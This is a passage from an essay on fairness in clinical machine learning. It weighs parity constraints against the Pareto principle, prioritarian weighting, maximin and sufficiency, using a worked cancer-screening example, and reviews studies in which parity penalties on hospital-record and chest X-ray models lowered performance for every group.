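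Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) answer the charge of strict egalitarianism in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* They argue that parity measures were never theories of just distribution. Such theories usually specify what each individual should get, and no real system delivers it. People therefore need to check both how far individuals are from the ideal and whether the shortfalls land unfairly on some groups. Parity measures check only the second. If the ideal is that doctors find every cancer, the deployed system falls short for 350 people, 250 of them in group 2, while the cap falls short for 500 people, evenly divided between the groups. On this account, a researcher can report a gap without endorsing the cap, but reporting only the gap skips the first check, which is the practice Mittelstadt and colleagues criticize.

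### Explaining the wrong by the harm

If unequal results are not wrong in themselves, defenders of the Pareto principle need another explanation of what is wrong with algorithms that disadvantage minorities. In *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, Thomsen first argues that no parity condition provides one. He imagines three hospitals that each use an algorithm to decide whether tumours are malignant, in a case where treatment has severe side effects.

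Malignant tumours are more common in one group at the first hospital, which creates the familiar problem with demographic parity. At the second, the algorithm is 99% accurate for the majority and 95% accurate for the minority, and nobody can improve the lower figure. Equal accuracy would then require misdiagnosing more majority patients, which would help no one in the minority.

In the third hospital, an untreated malignant tumour kills majority patients but not minority patients. The algorithm gives more false alarms for the majority and misses more tumours in the minority. The hospital could equalise the balance between these errors across the two groups by missing more tumours in the majority, but more majority patients would die. Thomsen sees no reason to do this, and concludes that failing to achieve parity cannot be what makes an algorithm discriminatory.

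An egalitarian could reply, as Temkin does, that levelling down is still better in one respect. Thomsen answers that egalitarians care about how well people's whole lives go, whereas a parity condition applies equally whether the group levelled down is better or worse off overall. If group 1 in the screening example were poorer and sicker than group 2 in other ways, the cap would make people's lives less equal, but equal opportunity would still require it.

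Thomsen's alternative explanation is harm. Whether lower accuracy harms a group depends on whether the developers could have improved that accuracy without making anyone else worse off. If they could have, better training would have prevented the errors, and the algorithm harms the people it misclassifies. If nobody could have improved the accuracy, those people are unlucky, but the algorithm's unequal treatment did not harm them.

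Equality can still matter. Thomsen imagines a hospital that uses an algorithm to diagnose the majority and flips a coin to diagnose the minority. Besides producing wrong diagnoses, the policy would humiliate minority patients and could encourage prejudice against them. Thomsen therefore accepts that developers have reason to make treatment more equal, until the harm from lost accuracy exceeds the harm prevented. This could justify the cap only if the stigma it prevented were worse than 150 missed cancers.

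### Letting each group prefer its own model

Ustun and colleagues turn the position into conditions that a developer can check. They start from a pooled model, which the developer trains on everyone without using group membership, and ask when it is fair to give groups different models instead. Write R(g, h) for the share of group g that model h gets wrong. Then two conditions must hold for every group g:

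- rationality: R(g, own model) ≤ R(g, pooled model)
- envy-freeness: R(g, own model) ≤ R(g, any other group's model)

If both conditions hold, a typical member of each group has no reason to hide or misreport their group. Neither condition limits the gap between groups.

If the pooled model in the screening example is the system as trained, the cap fails both conditions. Group 1 does worse than under the pooled model, and it would prefer group 2's model because the cap discards scores only for patients recorded as group 1. A patient in group 1 who claimed to belong to group 2 would raise their chance of having a cancer found from 75% to 90%. Penalised training gives everyone the same model, so no group can envy another, but it fails rationality for both groups.

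A constructed example from Ustun and colleagues shows that requiring equal accuracy can leave two groups worse off than separate models would. The groups each have about 600 people, and whatever suggests disease in group A suggests health in group B. Group A is slightly larger, so the pooled model follows its pattern and gets 33% of group A and 67% of group B wrong. Any model that ignores group membership can improve accuracy for one group only by reducing it equally for the other, so requiring equal accuracy gives both a 50% error rate. Separate models get only 33% wrong in each group. This is not a case of levelling down, because the constraint does help group B compared with the pooled model.

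With real data, separate models are riskier because each is trained on data from fewer people. Ustun and colleagues therefore split the population step by step and use held-out data to discard any set of models that some group would reject. On sleep apnoea data, with six groups defined by age and sex, the method produced two models. One group gained 31 percentage points of accuracy over the pooled model, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups shrank by 7 points. On lung cancer data, the largest gain was under 3 points, and the gap grew slightly. They found no statistically significant violation of either condition on any of the five datasets.

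Those results, from 2019, came from simple linear models, and more recent tests on images are less encouraging. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* compared a version of separate classifiers with a carefully tuned ordinary model on seven image datasets, two of them of skin conditions. The separate classifiers did better for both groups on one dataset and worse for both on three. Separate models can satisfy the Pareto principle, but developers have to test whether they do.

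### The choice of baseline

Many researchers replace the Pareto principle with a "no harm" test, which requires that no group be worse off than under some baseline. Unlike the Pareto principle, this test gives results that depend on the choice of baseline.

| Option | No group worse off than with doctors alone | No group worse off than with the system as trained | Not Pareto-dominated by any option |
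|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | yes | no | no |
| Deploy as trained | yes | yes | yes |
| Cap group 1 | yes | no | no |
| Penalised training | yes | no | no |
| Shift effort to group 2 | yes | no | yes |

Every option passes a strict no-harm test if the baseline is doctors alone, including the penalised system that misses 210 more cancers than it needs to. If the baseline is instead the system as trained, only the system as trained passes. Shifting effort to group 2 fails because group 1 falls from 90% to 84%, even though group 2 gains 5 points. With this baseline, the test gives group 1 a right to whatever the first version of the system happened to offer. The 2026 benchmark uses the ordinary model as its baseline and labels options like this shift "sub-optimal", ranking them below those that improve results for both groups. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* suggests combining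 equality with a floor for each group, set by what the group would get without any fairness requirement. This prevents levelling down, but in the screening example it would protect group 1's 90% in the same way.

The Pareto principle avoids this by comparing each option with all the others, without privileging any one system, which is why it permits the shift. What it permits still depends on which options are available. If the developer had a larger budget and could reach 90% for both groups, deploying the system as trained would itself be dominated. A hospital that can only buy the system or leave it has two options, while a developer who can collect new data has many more. Defenders can accept this and say that people with more power to improve a system bear more responsibility. Thomsen similarly treats a human doctor as one more possible system, so an algorithm causes harm if the hospital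 could do better without it.

A fairness method can also look harmless when it is compared only with a poorly tuned model, because a better-tuned one may still dominate it. The benchmark was designed to rule this out, using a thoroughly tuned ordinary model in the version closest to the best result seen for each group. Against that baseline, a method that penalises the gap between groups during training made both groups worse off on five of the seven datasets and improved results for both on none. Most of the specialised methods did not significantly outperform the ordinary model.

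### Averages and individual patients

The conditions in *Fairness without Harm* concern error rates, so they protect a group as a whole but not each of its members. Some members can still lose when the group gains, like the 20 people in group 2 whose cancers the doctors would have caught but the deployed system misses.

The same problem arises when developers check the wrong groups. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, tested models on six clinical datasets, with and without information such as age and sex. Adding this information to a model that screens for sleep apnoea reduced the overall error from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised it from 19.3% to 21.9% among women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% among men under 30. When models were built in the standard way, at least one group had a statistically significant loss on four of the six datasets. Fixing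 the loss for one group sometimes created a loss for another. On data from heart patients, one change removed a loss for older men but introduced one for older women.

Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest keeping several models and using whichever works best for each group, which is often possible when no single model suits everyone. However, it is hard to tell which model works best for a small group. The data contained 49 men under 30, so the rise in their error rate amounts to errors on one or two more people.

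Some researchers have tried to apply the idea to individuals. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) describes a method that sorts people into groups without demographic labels. It measures the share of people for whom the assigned model does no worse than the pooled model or any other group's model. *Envy-Free Classification* (2018) goes further and defines a classifier as envy-free only if no individual would prefer the treatment that someone else receives. This is too strict as an absolute requirement for diagnosis, because anyone whose cancer was missed would rather have been flagged. A test that flags some people and misses cancer in others would always fail.

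Defenders of the Pareto principle can reply that patients choose a test before they know its result. A woman in group 2 who cannot tell whether she would be among the 20 who do better with the doctors has good reason to want the system. This reply works only while she cannot tell. If the 20 are mostly older women, for instance, the system makes older women worse off, and the service should check this group separately and may need to keep the doctors' reading for them. Developers should therefore apply the principle to the smallest groups they can identify and measure reliably.

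### Incentives to build something better

The Pareto principle compares systems that exist now, and deploying a system that dominates today can discourage the work that would produce a better one. Suppose the developer would repair the screening system only if it were withheld for one round, and that the repaired version would reach 90% for both groups in the next. Over two rounds, deploying the system as trained misses 200 cancers in group 1 and 500 in group 2. Withholding it and then using the repaired version misses 400 and 450. Waiting therefore misses 50 fewer cancers in group 2 but 200 more in group 1, so neither option dominates the other over two rounds.

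This limits the principle but does not refute it, because the problem is only that someone listed too few options. The longer list may also include a better option. If the service could deploy the system now and still get the repair, perhaps by holding back part of the payment, it would miss 200 cancers in group 1 and 350 in group 2, which dominates both other plans.

Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can work as a protest. When a lawsuit tried to stop Benton County, Oregon, from extending marriage to same-sex couples, the county suspended all marriage licences until the courts settled whether the state's law was valid. Gay and lesbian residents understood this as support for their cause. But the county's suspension was public, temporary and part of a campaign. Quietly making a classifier worse puts no pressure on anybody, because people outside the project may not know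 that a better version exists. Couples could also marry once the dispute was over, while a patient whose cancer goes undetected may lose the chance of a cure.

### Choosing between undominated systems

Even when the options and groups are chosen correctly, the Pareto principle does not determine whether the service should deploy the system as trained or shift effort to group 2. Mittelstadt and colleagues would permit the shift because group 1's loss is necessary for group 2's gain, but that doesn't mean the service should make it. They propose minimum rate constraints to guide such decisions, but someone still has to set the minimum.

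The Pareto principle is an objection only to losses that help no one, and when resources are limited, a loss for one person is often a gain for another. Thomsen gives the example of a university that ranks applicants for 100 places. Changing the algorithm changes who gets in but not how many, so no ranking makes some applicants better off without making others worse off. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) likewise distinguishes losses that scarce resources make unavoidable from those caused by how developers enforce fairness.

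Thomsen's account is more useful here because it counts how much each error harms the person who suffers it. Compared with deployment, shifting effort leads to 60 more missed cancers in group 1 and 50 fewer in group 2. If every missed cancer does the same harm, deployment is slightly better. But people who are poorer or have worse access to care may suffer more from the same mistake, for example because nobody finds the cancer at a later appointment. If a missed cancer does more than 1.2 times as much harm in group 2 as in group 1, shifting effort causes less harm overall. Thomsen adds in a note that prioritarians have a further reason to favour people who are worse off, which applies even when each person suffers the same harm.

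## The case for giving priority to the worse off

The philosopher Thomas Nagel devised a case that separates the size of a benefit from the need of the person who receives it, and Otsuka and Voorhoeve assign numbers to it in *Equality versus Priority*. A parent has two teenage children, Ann, who is healthy, and Ben, who will soon develop a serious disability. If the family moves to the city, Ben can get special treatment, and the children's lifetime welfare will be 60 for Ann and 39 for Ben. If they move to a suburb, Ann will flourish but Ben will go without the treatment, and the figures will be 70 for Ann and 30 for Ben. Utilitarians, who care only about the sum of welfare, would choose the suburb, because its total is 100 rather than 99. Many people would choose the city for Ben's sake.

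An egalitarian can explain that choice by the smaller gap it leaves between the children. Parfit explains it by what he calls the Priority View, that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. He asks whether helping Ben would be just as urgent if Ben had no sister, and suspects that Nagel would say yes. He compares badly off people to climbers high on a mountain, who struggle to breathe because of the altitude and would struggle just as much if nobody were lower down.

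### Why levelling down gains nothing

Otsuka and Voorhoeve break the view into three claims. Each person's welfare has diminishing moral value, so a gain counts for less the higher the level it starts from. The value of one person's welfare does not depend on how anyone else fares. And people should make the sum of these values as large as possible:

value = v(welfare of person 1) + v(welfare of person 2) + …

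Here v rises with welfare, but more and more slowly, as the square root does. Using the square root, the city scores 13.99 and the suburb 13.84, so the city ranks higher even though the children's total welfare is lower there.

Parfit compares the priority view with the claim that an extra pound usually does less good to a rich person than to a poor one. That claim gives utilitarians a reason to share money more equally, but it has exceptions, since some ill or disabled people benefit less from each pound than healthy people do. The priority view has no such exceptions because it is a moral claim about welfare itself.

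If Ann now develops the same disability and falls to Ben's level, the gap disappears, but the formula has no term for the gap, so the only change is that Ann's term shrinks. Prioritarians can therefore deny that levelling down is better in any respect, which pluralist egalitarians cannot do. Otsuka and Voorhoeve, who are egalitarians, regard this as a defect. They think it is unfair that Ann does better than Ben through no fault of his, and that prioritarians give no weight to removing this unfairness.

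Prioritarians also have to decide how much extra weight to give the worse off. Parfit admits that prioritarianism does not settle this and that people must use their judgement, just as pluralists must when they weigh equality against welfare.

### Weighting the missed cancers

In the screening example, suppose that each missed cancer in group 2 counts as much as w missed cancers in group 1. The service should then choose the option with the lowest weighted total:

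weighted total = missed in group 1 + w × missed in group 2

| Option | Missed cancers, group 1 / group 2 | w = 1 | w = 1.2 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 300 / 350 | 650 | 720 | 1,000 |
| Deploy as trained | 100 / 250 | 350 | 400 | 600 |
| Cap group 1 | 250 / 250 | 500 | 550 | 750 |
| Penalised training | 280 / 280 | 560 | 616 | 840 |
| Shift effort to group 2 | 160 / 200 | 360 | 400 | 560 |

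Shifting effort adds 60 missed cancers in group 1 and prevents 50 in group 2, so it beats deployment only when w is above 1.2, as in the earlier comparison of harms. Deployment Pareto-dominates the other three options, so none of them beats it at any positive w.

The pluralist's formula ranks these five options the same way as a prioritarian weight of w = (½ + c)/(½ − c). A pluralist with c = 0.2, for example, ranks them like a prioritarian with w of about 2.3. If c is above one half, the cap beats deployment and w is negative. Pluralists, unlike prioritarians, need a separate rule to exclude this.

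Thomsen's account gives a higher w if a missed cancer does more harm in group 2. The priority view also gives a higher w if the patients in group 2 are worse off, even if the harm is the same. The two effects multiply. If a missed cancer does 10% more harm in group 2, and harm to its members matters 10% more because they are worse off, w is 1.21, which is just enough to justify shifting effort.

The figure of 1.2 is specific to this example, but developers can calculate the break-even weight from their own results by dividing the extra misses in one group by the misses avoided in the other. They can do this before anyone agrees on the right weight, and then ask whether a weight that high is plausible.

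### Maximin and sufficiency

In *A Theory of Justice*, the philosopher John Rawls proposed the difference principle, under which economic and social inequalities should benefit the worst-off group as much as possible. Parfit describes it as close to an extreme version of the priority view, in which the worst off have absolute priority. The general rule, maximin, is to make the worst position as good as possible. Maximin favours shifting the service's effort to group 2, because the lower of the two groups' sensitivities would then be 80%, compared with at most 75% under every other option.

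A prioritarian with w above 1.2 also favours the shift, but maximin would favour it almost regardless of how much group 1 lost. Suppose the only alternative to deployment were a version with 76% sensitivity in group 1 and 75.1% in group 2. Maximin favours this version, although it misses 140 more cancers in group 1 to find one more in group 2. A prioritarian would accept that only if w were above 140. Parfit finds absolute priority hard to justify for anyone who is not concerned with equality, because it is unclear why the smallest benefit to the worse-off group should outweigh any benefit to another. He thinks Rawls's view makes more sense if it starts from equality and allows departures only when they do not harm the worst off.

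Maximin alone also gives no reason to choose between the cap and deployment, because the lowest sensitivity is 75% in both. Parfit finds three incompatible answers to this kind of case in Rawls's book. Rawls prefers the equal distribution in one passage, treats the two as equally good in a diagram, and accepts elsewhere that the unequal one is better. Parfit takes the last to be Rawls's real view. Rawls asks which principles people would choose if they did not know their own position in society, and such people would want any gain that left nobody else worse off. This version of the principle, known as lexical, breaks ties in favor of the option that is better for the next-worst group, so it ranks deployment above the cap.

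Sufficiency is the view that what matters is whether everyone has enough. Crisp (2003), in *Equality, priority, and compassion*, objects that prioritarians can put small benefits for people who are already well off ahead of substantial benefits for people who are better off still. Sufficiency avoids this by giving no priority to people who already have enough.

In the screening example, the answer depends on where the floor is. If each group needs at least 80% sensitivity, only the shift passes. At 75%, deployment, the cap and the shift all pass, so the service needs a second rule, such as finding as many cancers as possible, to reject the cap. At 85%, every option fails, and the service has to decide whether the number of groups below the floor matters more than the size of the shortfall. Minimum rate constraints apply this kind of floor to models.

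### From patients to groups

Prioritarians care about badly off people, whereas the weight w applies to a group. In the screening example, the worst-off people are those whose cancers go undetected, and two such patients may be equally badly off even if they belong to different groups. If so, w is 1, and a prioritarian should deploy the system as trained, because that leaves the fewest people with undetected cancers.

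Maximin changes in the same way if the service applies it to individuals. Under each of the five options, some patients have an undetected cancer, so the worst position is equally bad in all of them. If the service breaks the tie by counting the people in that position, deployment is best, with 350 people against 360. The shift is better only if the service compares groups, or if a missed cancer leaves people in group 2 worse off than people in group 1. Rawls applied the difference principle to a representative member of the worst-off group, but he meant the group with the worst prospects in society, which may not be the group for which a scanner is least accurate. If group 1 were the poorer and sicker group, w would be below 1.

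A weight above 1 therefore needs a reason. Priority could go to people who are worse off over their whole lives, people who are worse off at the time, or people with more urgent needs. Parfit compares subsidising seaside holidays for the poor with treating a painful illness that sometimes affects the rich. He assumes that the treatment brings little relief, so the holidays do more good. Someone who would still fund the treatment gives priority to urgent needs rather than to people who are worse off overall. Parfit does not find this absurd, but sets it aside as a different kind of view.

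An undetected cancer is equally urgent in either group, and patients who have one may be equally badly off at the time, so only the whole-life version gives a clear reason to weight the groups differently. Suppose a missed cancer lowers any patient's lifetime welfare by 30 points, and patients in group 1 would otherwise have reached 80. With the square root as v, a missed cancer in group 2 counts 1.09 times as much if its members would otherwise have reached 70, and 1.21 times as much if they would have reached 60. With this function, a 20-point difference in lifetime welfare is therefore enough to justify the shift, but a 10-point difference is not.

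Patients in the same group also differ in how badly off they are. Suppose that half the patients in group 2 and a fifth of those in group 1 have had hard lives, and that missing a cancer in one of them counts 1.5 times as much as missing one in anybody else. If the system misses the same share of cancers among these patients as among the rest of their group, a missed cancer has an average weight of 1.25 in group 2 and 1.1 in group 1. The ratio is only about 1.14, so deployment is still better. A service that wants to help these patients might do more good by finding them in both groups and, for example, offering them earlier appointments than by treating membership of group 2 as a sign of disadvantage.

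### Versions for machine learning

Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, asked whether a fair model should give everyone an equal chance of a benefit or minimise harm to the least advantaged. Minimax fairness is the usual form of the second idea. With R(g, h) again standing for the error rate of model h in group g, the developer chooses

the model h with the smallest value of max over g of R(g, h)

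If errors are missed cancers, the maximum error rate, in the worst-served group, is 35% for withholding, 28% for penalised training, 25% for deployment and the cap, and 20% for the shift. The shift is therefore best under the rule.

Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro proposed minimax Pareto fairness in 2020. They add the condition that the chosen model must not be Pareto-dominated:

the model h, among those that no available model Pareto-dominates, with the smallest value of max over g of R(g, h)

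The extra condition matters when there is a tie. If the shift were unavailable, deployment and the cap would have the same worst error rate, and plain minimax would allow either. The extra condition rules out the cap, as Rawls's lexical principle does. Whether developers can train such models on clinical data is an empirical question.

Both rules are closer to maximin than to the priority view. If the cancer is inherently harder to see in group 2, the developer must keep accepting losses in group 1 as long as they bring an improvement in group 2, however small. Both rules are also based on error rather than welfare, so they treat the group with the most errors as the worst off, whatever its members' health or income.

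*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* links fairness measures to theories of justice. Its rule of equality with a floor for each group can be stated in terms of utility, meaning how good or bad a decision is for the person affected:

- expected utility in group 1 = expected utility in group 2
- expected utility in each group ≥ what that group would get without the constraint

If utility is the share of cancers found, none of the five options satisfies both conditions. Deployment leaves a gap between the groups, and the cap takes group 1 below 90%. Meeting both conditions would require raising group 2 to at least 90% without lowering group 1, which is beyond the developer's budget.

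Using utility does have an advantage over using error rates, because a developer can count a missed cancer as more harmful in a group whose members have less chance of a later diagnosis. If it is 1.5 times as harmful in group 2, equal expected losses would require a third fewer missed cancers per 1,000 patients with the disease in that group than in group 1. Equal sensitivity would then leave group 2 with worse results. But the first condition still requires equality. A prioritarian would not object to a gap that remained after the service had done as much as it reasonably could for group 2.

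### Systems that work better for disadvantaged patients

Giving priority to the worse off can also justify a performance gap in their favour. In *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, Grote and Keeling (2022) defend what they call affirmative algorithms, which perform better for disadvantaged groups than for advantaged ones.

Grote and Keeling's example is a system that Pierson and colleagues described in 2021 for judging the severity of knee pain from X-rays. Doctors usually grade these X-rays on a scale developed decades ago from a white British population, and it explains little of the greater pain that Black and poorer patients report. Pierson and colleagues trained their system to predict patients' own reports of pain, using a more diverse set of American patients, about 20% of them Black. The system explained much more of the difference than the scale did. Because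 the grade affects who gets surgery, the system could lead to more operations for Black patients who would otherwise get opioids. Grote and Keeling then suppose, for the sake of argument, that the system is less accurate for white patients.

They argue that patients can complain about an unfair diagnosis, but not about an unfair algorithm whose errors the doctor corrects. In their simplified example, a doctor correctly diagnoses 70% of Black patients and 90% of white patients, while the algorithm correctly diagnoses 90% of Black patients and 70% of white patients.

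| Who decides | Accuracy, Black patients | Accuracy, white patients |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 70% | 90% |
| Algorithm alone | 90% | 70% |
| Average of the two | 80% | 80% |
| Algorithm for Black patients, doctor for white patients | 90% | 90% |
| Doctor defers when unsure and the algorithm is confident | 90% | 90% |

Averaging the doctor's and the algorithm's judgments produces equal results, but both groups do better if each patient's diagnosis comes from the doctor or the algorithm, whichever is better for that group. Grote and Keeling reject simply dividing patients by race, because sending Black patients to an algorithm and white patients to a doctor would be degrading and would give doctors no reason to confront their own biases. They prefer that the doctor defer to the algorithm when unsure, perhaps with a heatmap showing which parts of the knee the algorithm relied on, so that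 doctors can learn from it.

The example shows how a parity constraint can backfire. If the developer degraded the algorithm to 70% for Black patients to equalise its accuracy across groups, no option in the table would give Black patients more than the 70% accuracy they already get from the doctor. But the figures for the combined decisions are assumptions. Averaging two judgements need not give an accuracy halfway between them, because the result depends on how often the doctor and the algorithm make the same mistakes. Deferring to the algorithm works only if doctors know when they are likely to be wrong. Grote and Keeling cite research showing that some clinicians hold false beliefs about Black patients' sensitivity to pain, and a doctor who is confident in those beliefs may never defer.

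They accept that the practical benefits are uncertain. If the extra pain comes from stress or physically demanding work rather than from the knee, more surgery could do harm. A clinic might also start with a careful arrangement and drift towards the plain division by race to save money. They therefore ask for a clear statement of the algorithm's purpose, regular audits, the involvement of affected patients and evidence from field trials.

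Their position is not purely prioritarian, because they allow affirmative algorithms only if the final decisions are fair, and their example measures fairness by parity. Suppose a better algorithm raised final accuracy to 95% for Black patients and left it at 90% for white patients. Applied strictly, the parity test would rule out this algorithm, and a clinic could pass the test by misdiagnosing another 5 in every 100 Black patients. A prioritarian would keep the better algorithm. So would a defender of the Pareto principle, because it makes no one worse off.

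### Gains and losses within one life

Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, object that prioritarians treat a risk to one person as though it were a conflict between two. They later illustrated this with a variation on Nagel's case. A parent's only child, Cathy, is equally likely to become disabled or stay healthy, and the parent must choose where to live before finding out which. In the city, Cathy's welfare would be 60 if healthy and 39 if disabled. In the suburb, it would be 70 or 30. Her expected welfare is 49.5 in the city and 50 in the suburb, so a parent who thinks only of Cathy's interests should choose the suburb. But if prioritarians apply their weights to each possible result, they must choose the city, for the same reason they chose it for Ann and Ben.

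Otsuka and Voorhoeve think this is a mistake. If Cathy becomes disabled in the suburb, the parent can tell her that the move was a reasonable gamble on her behalf. Nobody can say this to Ben, because the gain went to Ann. They think prioritarians overlook the fact that both of Cathy's possible futures belong to her, just as utilitarians overlook the fact that Ann and Ben are separate people.

Porter's *In Defence of the Priority View* (2012) replies that the argument depends on intuitions that prioritarians need not share. It is not obviously wrong to protect someone from the worst outcome, even if this slightly lowers their expected welfare. Porter grants that gambling with one person's prospects has a justification that is missing when the gains go to someone else, but denies that this justification must prevail. Suppose that Emma deserves ten years in prison, and a judge could instead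 give her an even chance of fifteen years or immediate freedom. Any gain or loss would be hers, but people who believe in deserved punishment would not see that as a reason to offer the gamble. Prioritarians can likewise hold that justice is about protecting people from bad outcomes. Porter recognises that the analogy is imperfect, since punishment does not usually aim at the good of the person punished.

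*Another Defence of the Priority View* (Parfit 2012) argues that the distinction between one-person and two-person cases is unstable. Suppose that one of two strangers, Tom and Ted, is at level 10 and the other is at 80, and each is equally likely to be the worse off. Someone can raise the worse off person to 20 or the better off person to 91. Otsuka agrees that the worse off person should get the benefit. Now suppose that only Tom is affected, and he is equally likely to be at 10 or at 80. His prospects are the same as before, so if he turns out to be at 10 and gets nothing, it is hard to see why he has a complaint in one case and not in the other. Parfit adds that egalitarians have a reason to help Tom in both cases if most other people are at 50. Otsuka and Voorhoeve's claim about single people applies only when the decision-maker sets aside how everyone else is doing.

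*In defense of priority (and equality)* also concludes that the priority view survives, but argues that prioritarians who defend it in this way can no longer use the levelling down objection against egalitarians. O'Brien (2026), in *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could Have Existed*, discusses a case of Otsuka's in which prioritarians seem able to explain an intuitive judgement that egalitarians cannot.

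The objection hardly affects the choice between deploying the screening system and shifting effort to group 2, because some people would gain and others would lose. Otsuka and Voorhoeve also favour the worse off in such cases. They would do so even when everyone faces the same risk beforehand, if it is certain that half the group will become severely impaired and half only slightly. A screening programme for thousands of people is much like this, since some of them are bound to do badly.

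The objection matters more when a doctor advises one patient. Suppose one test is better at finding slow-growing cancers, another is better at finding aggressive ones, and the first gives this patient a slightly higher expected benefit. A prioritarian doctor might recommend the second, against the patient's expected interests. The doctor can avoid the problem by explaining both tests and letting the patient choose, but a health service that buys one test for everybody cannot.

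## What happened when clinical models were trained for parity

In the screening example, a penalty for the gap between groups lowered sensitivity in both. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers ran this experiment on real hospital data, and most found that the harder they pushed a model towards parity, the worse it performed for every group. Those studies are still the main evidence that fairness constraints in medicine can harm everyone. Work from 2025 and 2026 on newer methods and kinds of model has produced more mixed results.

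### Penalising gaps in hospital records

In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020), Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah trained neural networks to predict outcomes such as death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, and readmission within 30 days. They used the records of 198,644 patients at Stanford's hospitals, 26,170 intensive-care patients at a hospital in Boston, and 8,074,571 hospital patients in Optum, an American database of insurance claims. They compared results by race and ethnicity, sex, and age. There were 25 combinations of database, outcome and attribute, with nine from Stanford, twelve from Boston, and four from Optum, whose data did not include race.

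A neural network learns by adjusting itself to make a number called the loss as small as possible. The loss is high when the model gives a low risk to patients who go on to have the outcome, or a high risk to patients who do not. Pfohl and colleagues added a second term:

quantity to minimise = loss + λ × violation

The violation measures how far the model is from parity, and λ (lambda) sets how heavily it counts. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training. As λ grows, the model gives up more accuracy to reduce the violation. For demographic parity, the simpler of two versions is:

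violation = sum over groups of (average predicted risk in the group − average predicted risk overall)²

For equal opportunity, the averages include only patients who had the outcome. Equalized odds adds a second sum for patients who did not. The other version compares the whole distribution of predicted risks, because two groups can have the same average and still differ in how many patients get very high scores. If the distributions match, the groups have parity at every threshold, which is stricter than parity at the one threshold a hospital uses. The three constraints, each in two versions, make six penalties. The researchers tried each penalty at ten values of λ between 0.001 and 10 for each of the 25 combinations, which made 1,500 penalised settings.

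With ordinary training, the Stanford readmission model had an AUROC of 0.66 for Black patients, 0.71 for white patients, 0.77 for Hispanic patients and 0.78 for Asian patients, although it was well calibrated in each group. Fairness penalties usually reduced the violation they targeted, but with few exceptions, each increase in the penalty weight λ for equal opportunity or equalized odds lowered AUROC for every group. Calibration generally got worse too. On the readmission model, the strongest equal opportunity penalty nearly eliminated the differences in predicted risk between age groups, but AUROC dropped sharply for all of them. The same kind of penalty applied to men and women slightly increased the violation it was supposed to remove.

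Demographic parity penalties were less predictable. Sometimes they hardly changed performance, and sometimes they improved it for one or more groups. At λ = 3.6, the readmission model's AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.69 for Black patients, the worst-served group. The gain is uncertain, though. The Stanford data contained 7,813 Black patients, 5.8% of whom were readmitted within 30 days, and the researchers tested the models on a tenth of the data. The test set therefore had about 45 readmissions among Black patients, so a few patients' scores could account for much of the difference.

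The results may overstate the harm of training for parity for two reasons. The researchers chose each network's size and training settings to suit the ordinary model, then reused them for the penalised versions. They also acknowledge that their penalties may exaggerate the losses compared with methods that impose parity as a strict constraint.

### Chest X-rays

*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary training with nine alternatives on two collections of chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR from Boston and CheXpert from Stanford. Four of the methods aimed at equalized odds, and three aimed to improve results for the worst-served patients. The two simpler methods were showing the model more images from smaller groups to balance the training data, and training a separate model for each group. The models were trained to detect a collapsed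 lung, a fracture, or an X-ray with nothing wrong, which radiologists call "no finding".

In the last task, a false positive is an ill patient whom the model labels healthy. At a fixed threshold, the ordinary model made this mistake more often for Black patients than for white patients, but it also correctly labelled a larger share of healthy Black patients. AUROC and calibration error did not differ significantly between the two groups, which suggests that the model ranked patients about equally well in both and that the gap in errors depended on where the threshold was set.

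Zhang and colleagues gradually increased λ, the weight on the fairness penalty, in three of the equalized odds methods. No measure improved for any group, except that sensitivity sometimes rose while specificity fell. With a large enough λ, the gaps in sensitivity and specificity disappeared, but AUROC fell substantially and calibration worsened. Zietlow and colleagues found the same pattern in face photographs. The pattern was easy to miss because when Zhang and colleagues chose each method's settings by the AUROC of the worst-served group, they mostly ended up with small values of λ, which hardly closed the gaps.

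None of the methods, including the three designed for the worst-served patients, beat simple balancing on any measure. Balancing sometimes did better than ordinary training or separate models, especially on AUROC. Zhang and colleagues recommend choosing a model that no other model Pareto-dominates.

### Mistakes in the labels

All of these results depend on the labels that mark which patients are ill. For MIMIC-CXR, the labels come from a program that searches radiologists' written reports for mentions of disease. Zhang and colleagues took 1,200 reports that the program had labelled "no finding", about 200 for each combination of sex and ethnic group, and asked a radiologist on their team to read them. The radiologist agreed with only 64.1% of these labels, so about 430 of the reports described something abnormal.

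The program's accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity, but it did differ by age, and was worst for patients over 80 and best for those aged 18 to 40. The models also did much worse for older patients. Some of that gap may therefore come from the labels, because even a model that read every X-ray correctly would appear to make many mistakes if the labels were wrong. A parity constraint could then make results worse for younger patients to match errors in the older patients' labels.

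The radiologist saw only the text of the reports, not the X-rays, and checked only those labelled "no finding", so the exercise did not measure how often the program reported a disease that was not there. Older patients often have several conditions, which makes their reports harder for people, as well as the program, to classify.

The researchers also compared the model's scores with outcomes that hospitals record more reliably. Calibration against the original labels did not differ significantly between groups. But among patients with the same predicted chance of having nothing wrong, those in the "other" ethnic category were more likely to die in hospital. A model can therefore look equally accurate for every group only because the labels don't capture the difference.

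### Training for the worst-served group

Since parity constraints mostly made things worse, some researchers tried to directly improve results for the worst-off group, as minimax fairness requires. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested this on five prediction tasks in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*. Three tasks used data from 212,140 Stanford patients to predict death in hospital, long stays and readmission. The other two predicted death in intensive care, one using 21,139 patients from Boston and the other using 30,680 from eICU, a database of hospitals across the United States.

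Researchers compared ordinary training with separate models for each group, balanced data, and a rule that picked the model with the best result for its worst-served group. They also tried five versions of distributionally robust optimisation, which gives extra weight during training to whichever group is doing worst.

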